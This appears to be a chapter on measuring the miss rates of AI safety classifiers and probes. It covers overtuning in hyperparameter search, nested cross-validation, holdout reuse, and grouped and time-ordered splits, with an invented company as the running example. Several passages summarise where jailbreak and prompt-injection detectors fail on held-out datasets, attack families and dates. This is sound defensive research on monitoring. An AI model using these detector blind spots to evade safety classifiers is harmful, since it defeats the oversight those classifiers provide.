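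*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this optimism in automated searches over machine-learning models. For each search, it compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that did best on the validation data. At the largest budget, the difference was 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, while a standard bound that treats the scores as independent gave 1.30. The 0.27 figure is uncertain because few searches reached that budget, but a company that corrected its miss rate as if its 100 scores were independent would probably overcorrect by a lot.

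### Overtuning and the gap between validation and test error

A search can make the reported number too low, and it can also choose a worse classifier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two. Write λ*ₜ for the incumbent after t settings and test(λ) for the true error of the classifier trained with setting λ. The gap between validation and test error, which they call meta-overfitting, is

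gap = test(λ*ₜ) − val(λ*ₜ)

Overtuning occurs when a search ends on a setting with worse true error than one it had earlier ranked best. Its size is

overtuning = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), taken over all incumbents up to t

Schneider and colleagues also divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first setting:

relative overtuning = overtuning / [test(λ*₁) − min test(λ*ₛ)]

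Suppose the company's search had these three incumbents:

| Incumbent | Validation miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st setting | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10th setting | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 60th setting (final) | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The final gap is 1.7 points and the overtuning is 0.5 points. The search gained one point and then lost half of it, so relative overtuning is 0.5. If the final setting had a true miss rate of 3.2%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the company would have done better to keep the first setting it tried.

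A gap can occur without overtuning. In the example with 100 equally good settings, the gap is 1.4 points, but there is no overtuning because no choice could have been better or worse. Schneider and colleagues prove that overtuning, however, requires a gap for at least one incumbent. They consider the gap less important because a search uses validation error mainly to rank settings. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a good classifier. But a company that relies on its classifier to stop dangerous outputs also needs to know the miss rate, so both the gap and overtuning matter for safety classifiers.

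### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed search results from seven earlier studies, which used random search or fixed grids, mostly on tabular data. They excluded about 38.5% of the runs, in which the search improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because relative overtuning is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the search ended on a setting worse than the first one it tried.

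The 10% is therefore a share of the runs that had progress to lose. The excluded runs include searches where no incumbent beat the first setting, and some of those probably also ended on a worse setting. However, Schneider and colleagues had to estimate true error on finite test sets, and picking the best of several noisy test errors makes overtuning look larger than it is. The results also varied a lot between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and lost all progress in more than 15%.

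To find out what drives overtuning, they fitted mixed models (regressions that allow for differences between datasets) to 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. The table shows the models' coefficients converted into odds. The results for the two Bayesian optimization programs come from a separate comparison, which used AUC and 250 settings per search.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by | Relative overtuning when it occurs |
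|---|---|---|
| 5,000 observations instead of 500 | 0.53 | Smaller |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one 80/20 split | 0.75 | Smaller |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one split | 0.62 | Smaller |
| AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 | Smaller |
| Log loss (a penalty on confident errors) instead of accuracy | 1.2 | Smaller |
| Bayesian optimization with HEBO instead of random search | 1.1 | Smaller |
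| Bayesian optimization with SMAC3 instead of random search | 1.2 | Smaller |

Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles removes some of the noise that misleads a search. Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more likely but less severe. Compared with random search, HEBO chose settings closer to the best it had tried, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference on that measure. Longer searches also made overtuning more likely, but in the fitted model the odds were about the same after 250 settings as after 500.

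The learning method mattered most. Compared with Elastic Net, a linear model with a penalty on its coefficients, the odds were 3.3 times as high for a neural network and 5 times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. A simple probe resembles Elastic Net, so it may be among the safer classifiers to tune. But nobody has run this analysis on probes, and a company with 500 harmful outputs has little data in the class it cares about most.

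In one of their results, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Some searches drew new splits for each setting instead of reusing the same ones. With a single validation split and AUC as the score, this made overtuning less likely and led to better final settings, but it also widened the gap between validation and test error. A plausible reason is that new splits make the chance errors in the settings' scores less alike. The winning score is then more optimistic, but a setting can no longer win the whole search just because it suits one particular split.

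### Is tuning on the test set so bad?

Textbooks forbid choosing hyper-parameters on the test data, the data reserved for scoring the final choice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, broke the rule on purpose to see what it costs. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight network designs for each benchmark and 30 runs for each design. In every run they drew 30 random settings, including the random seed, and trained a model with each. They then picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test data:

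Δ = test accuracy of the test-tuned winner − test accuracy of the validation-tuned winner

The average gain for a network design was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and between 1.3 and 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Both rules picked the same setting in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs but in only 13% of the runs on MRPC, another small language task. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of adjacent designs swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they report it openly.

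This finding and that of Schneider and colleagues can both be right, because the two papers measure different things. Δ compares the chosen setting with the best of all the settings tried, whereas overtuning compares it only with earlier incumbents, so overtuning can never be larger than Δ when both use the same runs and test data. The papers also use different standards to judge the size of a loss. If a search gains 0.2 points of accuracy and then loses them again, Schneider and colleagues count it as having lost all its progress, while Fregonara and colleagues would see a loss no larger than the usual variation between CIFAR-10 runs.

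The two studies conflict more directly on search length. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one experiment with 100 settings instead of 30 and found no meaningful change, whereas Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning in longer searches. But the repeated experiment also used much larger validation and test sets, which should reduce overtuning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the extra settings.

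The claim about rankings may not generalise either. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, ranked 12 learning methods on 115 datasets. Gradient boosting came first when they scored each method by its best cross-validated result, but third when they removed the selection bias. It had one more hyper-parameter than its two closest rivals, which may have given it more chances to score well by luck. The designs that Fregonara and colleagues compared had the same hyper-parameters within each benchmark, so the bias was similar for all of them.

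A small loss of accuracy can also be a large error in a miss rate. The RTE test sets had about 500 examples, and the company has about as many harmful outputs. If the gain from tuning on test data scales with sampling noise, which is only a rough guess, the RTE results suggest that the company would report 1.2% to 1.6% for a classifier that misses 2%. That is much closer to the true rate than 0.6%, but still a serious understatement. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search, and they acknowledge that Bayesian optimization or manual tuning by developers could overfit more.

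### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias by testing the whole search on data that the search never used. Unlike the procedure to which Bates and colleagues give the same name, it includes a search over settings:

1. Split the data into K outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run the full search, scoring every setting by L-fold cross-validation.
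3. Train a classifier with the winning setting on all the remaining data.
4. Test it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold and average the errors.
6. Run the search once more on all the data, and deploy a classifier trained with the setting that wins.

With the 100 equally good settings, the inner loops would select winners with overly optimistic scores, but the outer loop would still give about 2% on average. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the statisticians Varma and Simon found the resulting estimate almost unbiased. This works only if every choice is made inside the inner loop. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) explains that even choosing features on the full dataset leaks information about the outer folds. Choosing a safety classifier's threshold on the full dataset causes the same problem.

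This procedure requires K × L × S model fits for a search over S settings, plus K more for step 3. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 100 settings, the company needs about 10,000 fits, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary search. That is feasible for a probe that trains in seconds on stored activations, but usually not for a fine-tuned language model. For such a model, the company can use the 80/20 split described earlier, running the search on the larger part and testing only the selected setting on the smaller one. This requires no extra fits.

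Each outer fold may produce a different winning setting, so the average describes the search procedure rather than any single setting. The average also does not affect which setting the company deploys, because step 6 determines that. Wainer and Cawley conclude that developers who only want to choose a learning method can usually skip the nesting. When choosing among the three best methods, the ordinary and nested procedures picked the same one 71% of the time, and otherwise the difference in accuracy was too small to matter in practice. But none of their methods had more than three hyper-parameters, none of their datasets was text, and they are less confident about deep networks. Their advice also does not apply to a company that needs to know its miss rate, because the ordinary search still underestimates the error.

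### Limiting repeated peeking

Nested cross-validation requires that a program can repeat every choice inside each fold. Developers who look at a test result, change the classifier and test again are also searching, but a program cannot repeat their choices.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept out of training), each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin flip. They then kept the features that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout. The holdout accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new coin flips.

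Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the holdout data. The developers can ask for any average, such as the miss rate of a new classifier:

1. Compute the miss rate on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a tolerance T, with some random noise added, return the training figure.
3. Otherwise return the holdout figure with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
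4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Developers whose classifiers do not overfit learn almost nothing about the holdout data, so they cannot tune to its quirks. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against the budget.

Thresholdout suits large errors better than small ones. Dwork and colleagues used a tolerance of 4 percentage points in their experiment. At that tolerance, Thresholdout would usually report a miss rate of 0.5% for a classifier that misses 0.5% of harmful outputs in training and 4% in the holdout. A smaller tolerance needs far more data. To guarantee answers within 1 point for 100 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, their theorem requires about 1.4 billion holdout items, though they say the values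 in the proof are not meant for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives another bound for Thresholdout, but it is never smaller than T/√β, where T is the tolerance and β is the allowed chance of failure. With a tolerance of 1 point and β at 5%, the bound is at least about 4.5 points.

A company with 500 harmful outputs could use a simpler idea from the same paper by Dwork et al., which is to reveal less about each test result. If a colleague keeps the holdout data and answers only "pass" or "fail", ten answers can form at most 1,024 sequences. The chance that the next result is misleading then grows by a factor of at most 1,024, so a risk of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand. The developers don't see the exact miss rate after each change, but they can still ask for it once at the end.

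These remedies give a reliable estimate only for R(P). The guarantees for the reusable holdout require independent draws from P, and the outer folds of nested cross-validation come from the same labelled data used for training and tuning. If five testers produced all 500 of the company's harmful outputs, even a perfect nested search would estimate only how often the classifier misses further harmful outputs from those five testers.

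## Splitting by dataset, attack family and date instead of at random

Suppose five testers produced the invented company's 50 disguised outputs, each by writing one story template and filling it with ten different harmful requests. Random folds scatter every template across the training and test data, so cross-validation measures how well the classifier recognises templates it has already seen. To measure how well the classifier handles new templates, the company can keep each template in a single fold. It can do the same with datasets, attack families or dates, depending on the kind of future data for which it wants to predict performance.

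### How random folds leak

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about test items that the classifier would not have once deployed. If an output has one near-duplicate and the data are split at random into ten folds, there is a 90% chance that the near-duplicate is in the training data when the output is tested. If ten outputs share a template, an average of about eight of the other nine are in the training data when one is tested, and the chance that none of them are is one in a billion.

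Suppose the company holds out one template at a time and the number of missed disguised outputs rises from 6 to 15. The miss rate on disguised outputs then goes from 12% to 30%, and the overall miss rate from 2% to 3.8%, though the company would deploy the same classifier either way.

Formatting can also leak the label, even when no two items are alike. If all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, any quirk of either collection predicts the label. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of collections like these and got over 98% accuracy on a random test split. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, usually scored above 95% on the same data. The probes could therefore have scored well without recognising harm, though this doesn't prove that they relied on wording.

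The probes did badly on prompts from new sources. After training on harmless prompts from one dataset and harmful prompts from another, they missed between 57% and nearly 100% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and between 70% and 100% of those in HarmBench. They did better on an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, of which they wrongly flagged 5% to 21%.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two of the datasets to change their style, the probes flagged at most 17%. This is good evidence that the probes had learned the style of the harmful prompts. But training on a single source of harmful prompts is an extreme case, because nothing in such data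 distinguishes harm from the style of that source.

### Keeping related items together

To make a grouped split, the company gives every item i a group label g(i) and requires that

if g(i) = g(j), then items i and j go in the same fold

Grouped cross-validation keeps all items from the same group in one fold, and is otherwise the same as ordinary cross-validation. The group can be a template, an author, a dataset or an attack family. A time-ordered split instead uses only items from before a cut-off date for training and only later ones for testing.

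| Split | What training leaves out | Future it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random tenth of the items | More items from the same sources, templates and period |
| Grouped by template or author | Every item with one template or author | A new template or author |
| Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) | One whole source dataset | Text from a new source, with its own topics, format and labelling habits |
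| Leave-one-attack-family-out | Every item from one attack family | A kind of attack that nobody has collected yet |
| Time-ordered | Everything after the cut-off date | The months after deployment |

Grouped splits still rely on a version of the i.i.d. assumption, but for groups instead of items. For example, suppose a dataset has five attack templates and a classifier misses 30% of the attacks from held-out templates. That rate predicts the miss rate on next year's templates only if the new templates resemble the five about as much as the five resemble each other.

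An item can also belong to several groups. If all five testers used the same ten requests, holding out one template still leaves each of its requests in the training data, in the other four templates. The company can test only on outputs whose template and request are both absent from the training data, but each model then trains on less data.

Grouping also leaves far fewer independent tests. Suppose the 15 misses are spread over the five templates as 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9. The usual 95% interval for the miss rate treats the 50 outputs as independent and runs from 17% to 43%. An interval that treats the templates as five draws runs from 0% to almost 80%. Writing more stories from the same templates would hardly narrow that range, because the company would still have tested only five disguises.

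### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the choice of split matters for real safety classifiers. It combines 18 public datasets, for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), instructions planted in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions. The classifiers were mainly linear probes on the activations of four language models.

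Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. To score each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 16, then pooled the scores from all 17 to compute a single AUC and compared it with the AUC from ordinary 5-fold cross-validation.

| Language model | AUC, 5-fold | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
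| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) For Llama, the 5-fold AUC means a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time. Under LODO this happens 8.8% of the time, 22 times as often. A conventional test set would not have revealed the problem, because the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test splits that come with six of the datasets.

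Accuracy on the same six datasets was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower under LODO than on the official test split. The false alarm rate on the office emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and the miss rate on the password-extraction prompts, which are all harmful, rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

The average also hides large differences between sources. Among the six datasets that contain only harmful prompts, the Llama probe's miss rate under LODO ranged from 1% on InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool results, to 57% on HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model missed every InjecAgent prompt. A company could not have predicted from cross-validation which source its classifier would fail on.

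This may be partly because the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict the source dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time on the activations that the Llama probe uses, compared with about 6% for guessing. It reached 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, each ideally standing for one concept.

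Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
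| Giving every attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0 |
| Switching off features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. Removing the 16 directions improved accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of harmful emails but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Apparently some of the directions that reveal a prompt's source also help to detect harm, so developers cannot simply delete them.

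### How far to trust the gap

The benchmark makes it unusually easy for a probe to learn which dataset a text came from instead of whether it is harmful. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful and five are entirely harmless, so identifying the source often gives the label. Under LODO, the office emails are all harmless and another set of emails is all harmful, so a probe trained without one of them may learn to associate emails in general with the other's label. A company whose harmful and harmless outputs come from the same chatbot might see a smaller gap.

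Fomin replies with a comparison restricted to six datasets that contain both classes. Excluding one that is 95% harmful, the average gap is 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so the gap is not confined to single-class datasets. But the probes could still have learned misleading cues from single-class datasets if those remained in the training data. The 12.5 points are also a difference in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC.

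Fomin discloses that the two accuracies behind each dataset's gap come from different samples. Ordinary accuracy is measured on the dataset's official test split, and LODO accuracy on a separate pool of at most about 10,000 prompts. Chance could easily explain the 2.5-point gap on one dataset with only 116 test prompts, but not the 25.4-point gap, which is based on 10,000 prompts in each sample. A systematic difference between the samples might still account for some of the larger gap.

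Pooling scores from different models can distort the AUC, as with models A and B earlier, and the risk is greater under LODO than in ordinary cross-validation. Five random folds produce similar probes, but LODO leaves a different dataset out of each probe's training data, so the probes' scores may be on quite different scales. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

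Pooling is hard to avoid here, because a dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own. Fomin reports that giving every dataset equal weight lowers average accuracy only slightly, from 81.8% to 80.6%. This suggests that a few large datasets don't dominate the result, but it doesn't address the mixing of score scales from different probes. The separate AUCs for the six datasets with both classes are more helpful here. They range from 0.655 to 0.994, so some of the weakness remains even when a single probe ranks all the examples.

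The reported 95% interval for the LODO AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is far too narrow for predicting performance on new sources, because its width reflects only the number of prompts. The six entirely harmful datasets have an average miss rate of 27%. Treating them as six draws from a larger population of datasets gives an interval of roughly 5% to 49%.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. For each feature j of the sparse autoencoder, Fomin compares its weight wⱼ in a classifier trained on everything with its weight wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ in a classifier trained without dataset i:

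retention of feature j = the smallest value of wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half, which suggests that they were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Yet removing all the shortcuts lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensate, and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

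These objections cast doubt on the exact size of the gap, but not on its existence. The gap appears on four language models, in both accuracy and AUC, and on both mixed and single-class datasets.

### Holding out attack families

Datasets often overlap in the kinds of attack they contain, so a classifier tested on a new dataset may already have seen its attack families in training. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and tested whether probes transferred between methods. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a prompt was harmful. On a random split, they were at least 70% accurate on every model and above 80% on three of the five. On methods held out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on particular methods was often worse than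 guessing. The probes failed to transfer even though they had probably seen the same requests in training under other methods.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *MECHAUDIT-40*. They collected 40 published attack methods in eight categories and ran them on five language models, keeping related prompts, conversations and tasks on the same side of each split. Their detector, MechAudit, combines a classifier trained on known attacks with a measure of how far the model's activations are from those on harmless text. It raises a flag if either the classifier's score or the distance is high enough.

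With one method held out at a time, MechAudit missed 18.9% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.7%. With a whole category held out, it missed 21.9% at about the same false alarm rate. Guo and colleagues also tested simpler detectors, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms:

| Detector | Average miss rate on held-out methods | Miss rate on its worst method |
|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 18.9% | 49.6% |
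| Linear classifier on all layers | 9.3% | 99.5% |
| Classifier that counts short text sequences | 7.3% | 100% |

The text classifier has the best average but misses every attack that uses one particular method. Attackers can choose their method, so a company should look at the worst group as well as the average. The 7.3% also shows that removing an entire method from training does not remove every superficial cue, because most of the 40 methods evidently share some traces in their wording with other methods.

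Guo and colleagues also held out a language model and an attack category together, using a threshold set on other models. The detector still ranked attacks above most harmless text, with an AUC of 0.915, but it missed 95% of the attacks because they scored below the threshold. A company that runs its classifier on a new version of its chatbot would face the same risk, and a split by attack family alone would not reveal it.

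Guo and colleagues tried to predict from activations whether an attack would succeed. Pooling all records gave an AUC of 0.656, but giving each combination of attack and language model equal weight reduced it to 0.512, barely better than guessing. The pooled AUC was higher because the predictor could raise it by learning which combinations usually succeed. Pooling can therefore overstate performance, though in LODO it may understate it.

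Guo and colleagues did not report a random split for comparison, so their results can't show how much leakage they avoided. They also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Malware researchers faced these problems years earlier, because new malware is often a variant of an existing family. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *TESSERACT* that random folds usually put at least one member of every family in the training data. A deployed classifier also has to classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

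TESSERACT tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malware caught. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

| Training and test data | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
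| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row imitates real use, and it has the lowest scores. Some of the drop may come from training on one year of apps instead of nine-tenths of the apps from three years. The third row reflects a mistake that is easy to make with safety classifiers too. If a company's harmful prompts come from a 2023 collection and its harmless ones from this year's traffic, the classifier can learn to tell the years apart. For the Android apps, the presence of a recently introduced system function could reveal an app's date.

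An unrealistic share of malware can hide the effect of splitting by date. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of both the training and test apps malware, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, almost as high as in cross-validation. But a classifier that flags every app would score 0.95 on that test set, compared with 0.18 when 10% of the apps are malware. Retraining helps, but classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time, according to *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study.

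Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They combined about 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data to tell the two apart. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

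A company that retrains its classifier regularly needs a rolling version of the test, in which each week's classifier labels the following week's prompts. Piet and colleagues retrained their classifier every week on its own predicted labels, with no human labels after the first month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained classifier missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for one that was not retrained.

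Those low miss rates probably depend on how slowly the dataset changes. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to how many votes each had on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time. Each template appears about 39 times on average, so many fall on both sides of any cut-off date. Two kinds of automatically generated attack were absent from the data, and the retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of their prompts that drew a harmful reply.

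The underlying language model may also leak information from after the cut-off date. The Llama model came out in 2024, so its training text may include jailbreaks posted later in 2023. A strict time-ordered test would also need a language model from before the cut-off date. Labels can cause the same problem. If the company relabels last year's outputs using what it knows today, it is training on information it could not have had at the time.

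### When grouped splits are too pessimistic or too optimistic

A grouped split is too pessimistic if much of the future traffic comes from groups the company already knows. Attackers reuse templates that work, and the deployed classifier trains on all the groups, including each one that the split held out. If a share q of future items comes from new groups, then

miss rate = (1 − q) × miss rate on known groups + q × miss rate on new groups

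At the company, random folds give a miss rate of 12% for disguised outputs from known templates, and grouped folds give 30% for new templates. If half of next year's disguised outputs use new templates, the company should expect to miss 21% of them overall. It could estimate q from dated records as the share of last month's disguised outputs that used a previously unseen template. But the estimate would probably be too low, since a template that gets past the classifier is less likely to be recorded.

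LODO can also underestimate performance when the datasets use different definitions of harm. A probe trained on requests for dangerous information can't be expected to flag an attempt to extract a password. If the company already knows which policy it will enforce, it can relabel the datasets to match, which may shrink the gap.

A grouped split gives overly optimistic results if data similar to the held-out group stays in training. In Fomin's benchmark, AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar requests. Holding them out one at a time gave a miss rate of 29%, while holding out both together gave 55%. About 10.5% of the prompts in the benchmark were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless. If two datasets share a prompt and only one is held out, the other copy stays in training, although Fomin says that leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation eliminates this leakage. The remaining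 copies probably make the false alarm rate under LODO look slightly better than it should.

Choosing settings by their score on held-out groups makes that score optimistic, as with any search over settings. Fomin picked the layer for the Gemma and Qwen probes by leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) accuracy, so the LODO results for those models may be slightly too high.

Every group in these tests also consists of attacks that someone has already collected, mostly without trying them against the classifier under test. Fomin states that LODO does not measure adversarial robustness, and that a classifier with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it. The company's 30% is an average over five templates its testers happened to write. An adaptive attacker would try them all and keep using the one that got through nine times out of ten.

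## Choosing a classifier when validation data differ from deployment data

Suppose the invented company compares its current classifier, A, with a new one, B. A misses 4 of the 450 plain harmful outputs and 6 of the 50 disguised ones, or 2% overall. B misses 9 plain ones and 2 disguised ones, or 2.2% overall. A does better on the validation data, where a tenth of the harmful outputs are disguised. But if half are disguised in deployment, A misses 6.4% and B misses 3%. B does better whenever disguised outputs make up more than about 12% of the harmful ones.

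A company that picks the classifier with the lowest R(P) is therefore assuming that the same classifier also has the lowest R(Q), or close to it. There is good evidence that this assumption often holds for image classifiers, and also that it can fail badly.

### When accuracy before and after a shift rises together

The optimistic evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. On many pairs of datasets the results fell almost exactly on a line:

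Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The fit had an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.996 for a rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Accuracy on Q could be much lower than on P, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

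If safety classifiers behaved like this, the company could choose one by ordinary cross-validation and worry only about the size of the error. However, the line describes models that range from poor to excellent, while developers usually choose among candidates with similar scores. For such candidates, even a little scatter around the line can determine which is best after the shift.

Under some shifts, there was no linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift. On tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy before the shift had anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two classes, to 95% after it. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so unlucky random seeds were not the whole explanation.

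### When the correlation fails

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with higher accuracy before the shift did worse after it. In such cases, choosing by validation accuracy rules out the models that would do best after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. For example, a classifier might fit mislabelled prompts by relying on their formatting, which barely reduces accuracy until the formatting changes.

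A strong correlation can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for coherent subsets on which the correlation did not hold, and found them in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there looked good. Because the method looks for bad subsets, it provides little evidence about how a typical subset behaves. But attackers also look for bad subsets, and they can send more inputs from the ones they find.

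The benchmarks may be too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the original data correlates with accuracy on shifted data because many test sets lack shifts that make a misleading shortcut harmful. Safety data may well include such shifts, since Fomin could accurately identify a prompt's source dataset from a language model's activations.

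Unlabelled deployment data may not be enough to choose a classifier. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict a model's accuracy after a shift without new labels. These methods failed on datasets where a misleading cue was strongly correlated with the label, but they ranked models fairly well on subgroups without such a cue.

### How Google DeepMind chose its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues deliberately validated and tested their Gemini probes on different kinds of data. They trained on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations because training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute. They tested on several kinds of prompt that they had not used in training or validation.

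| Prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary and harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | No | No | Yes |

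Even the ordinary prompts differed between the datasets. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. The validation set had no coding prompts, while the test set had only coding prompts.

With just two kinds of validation data, the weighted error that the researchers minimised reduces to

validation loss = (50a + 5m) / 55

where a is the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts and m is the miss rate on short attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms costs as much as ten points of missed attacks. The weight of 2 on harmless security questions affects only the test loss, which applies the same weights to all the test data.

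For each architecture, meaning each probe design, the researchers trained probes with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the seed whose validation loss was the median, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across architectures, but by only 0.003 for the median architecture. Changing the architecture mattered far more. Kramár and colleagues report a test loss of 0.064 for the simplest probe and 0.025 for the best architecture, both at the median seed. (Their detailed results give 0.027 for the best median seed and 0.025 only after seed selection, which hardly changes the conclusion.)

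| Probe | Test loss, median seed | Test loss, chosen seed | Test loss, best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
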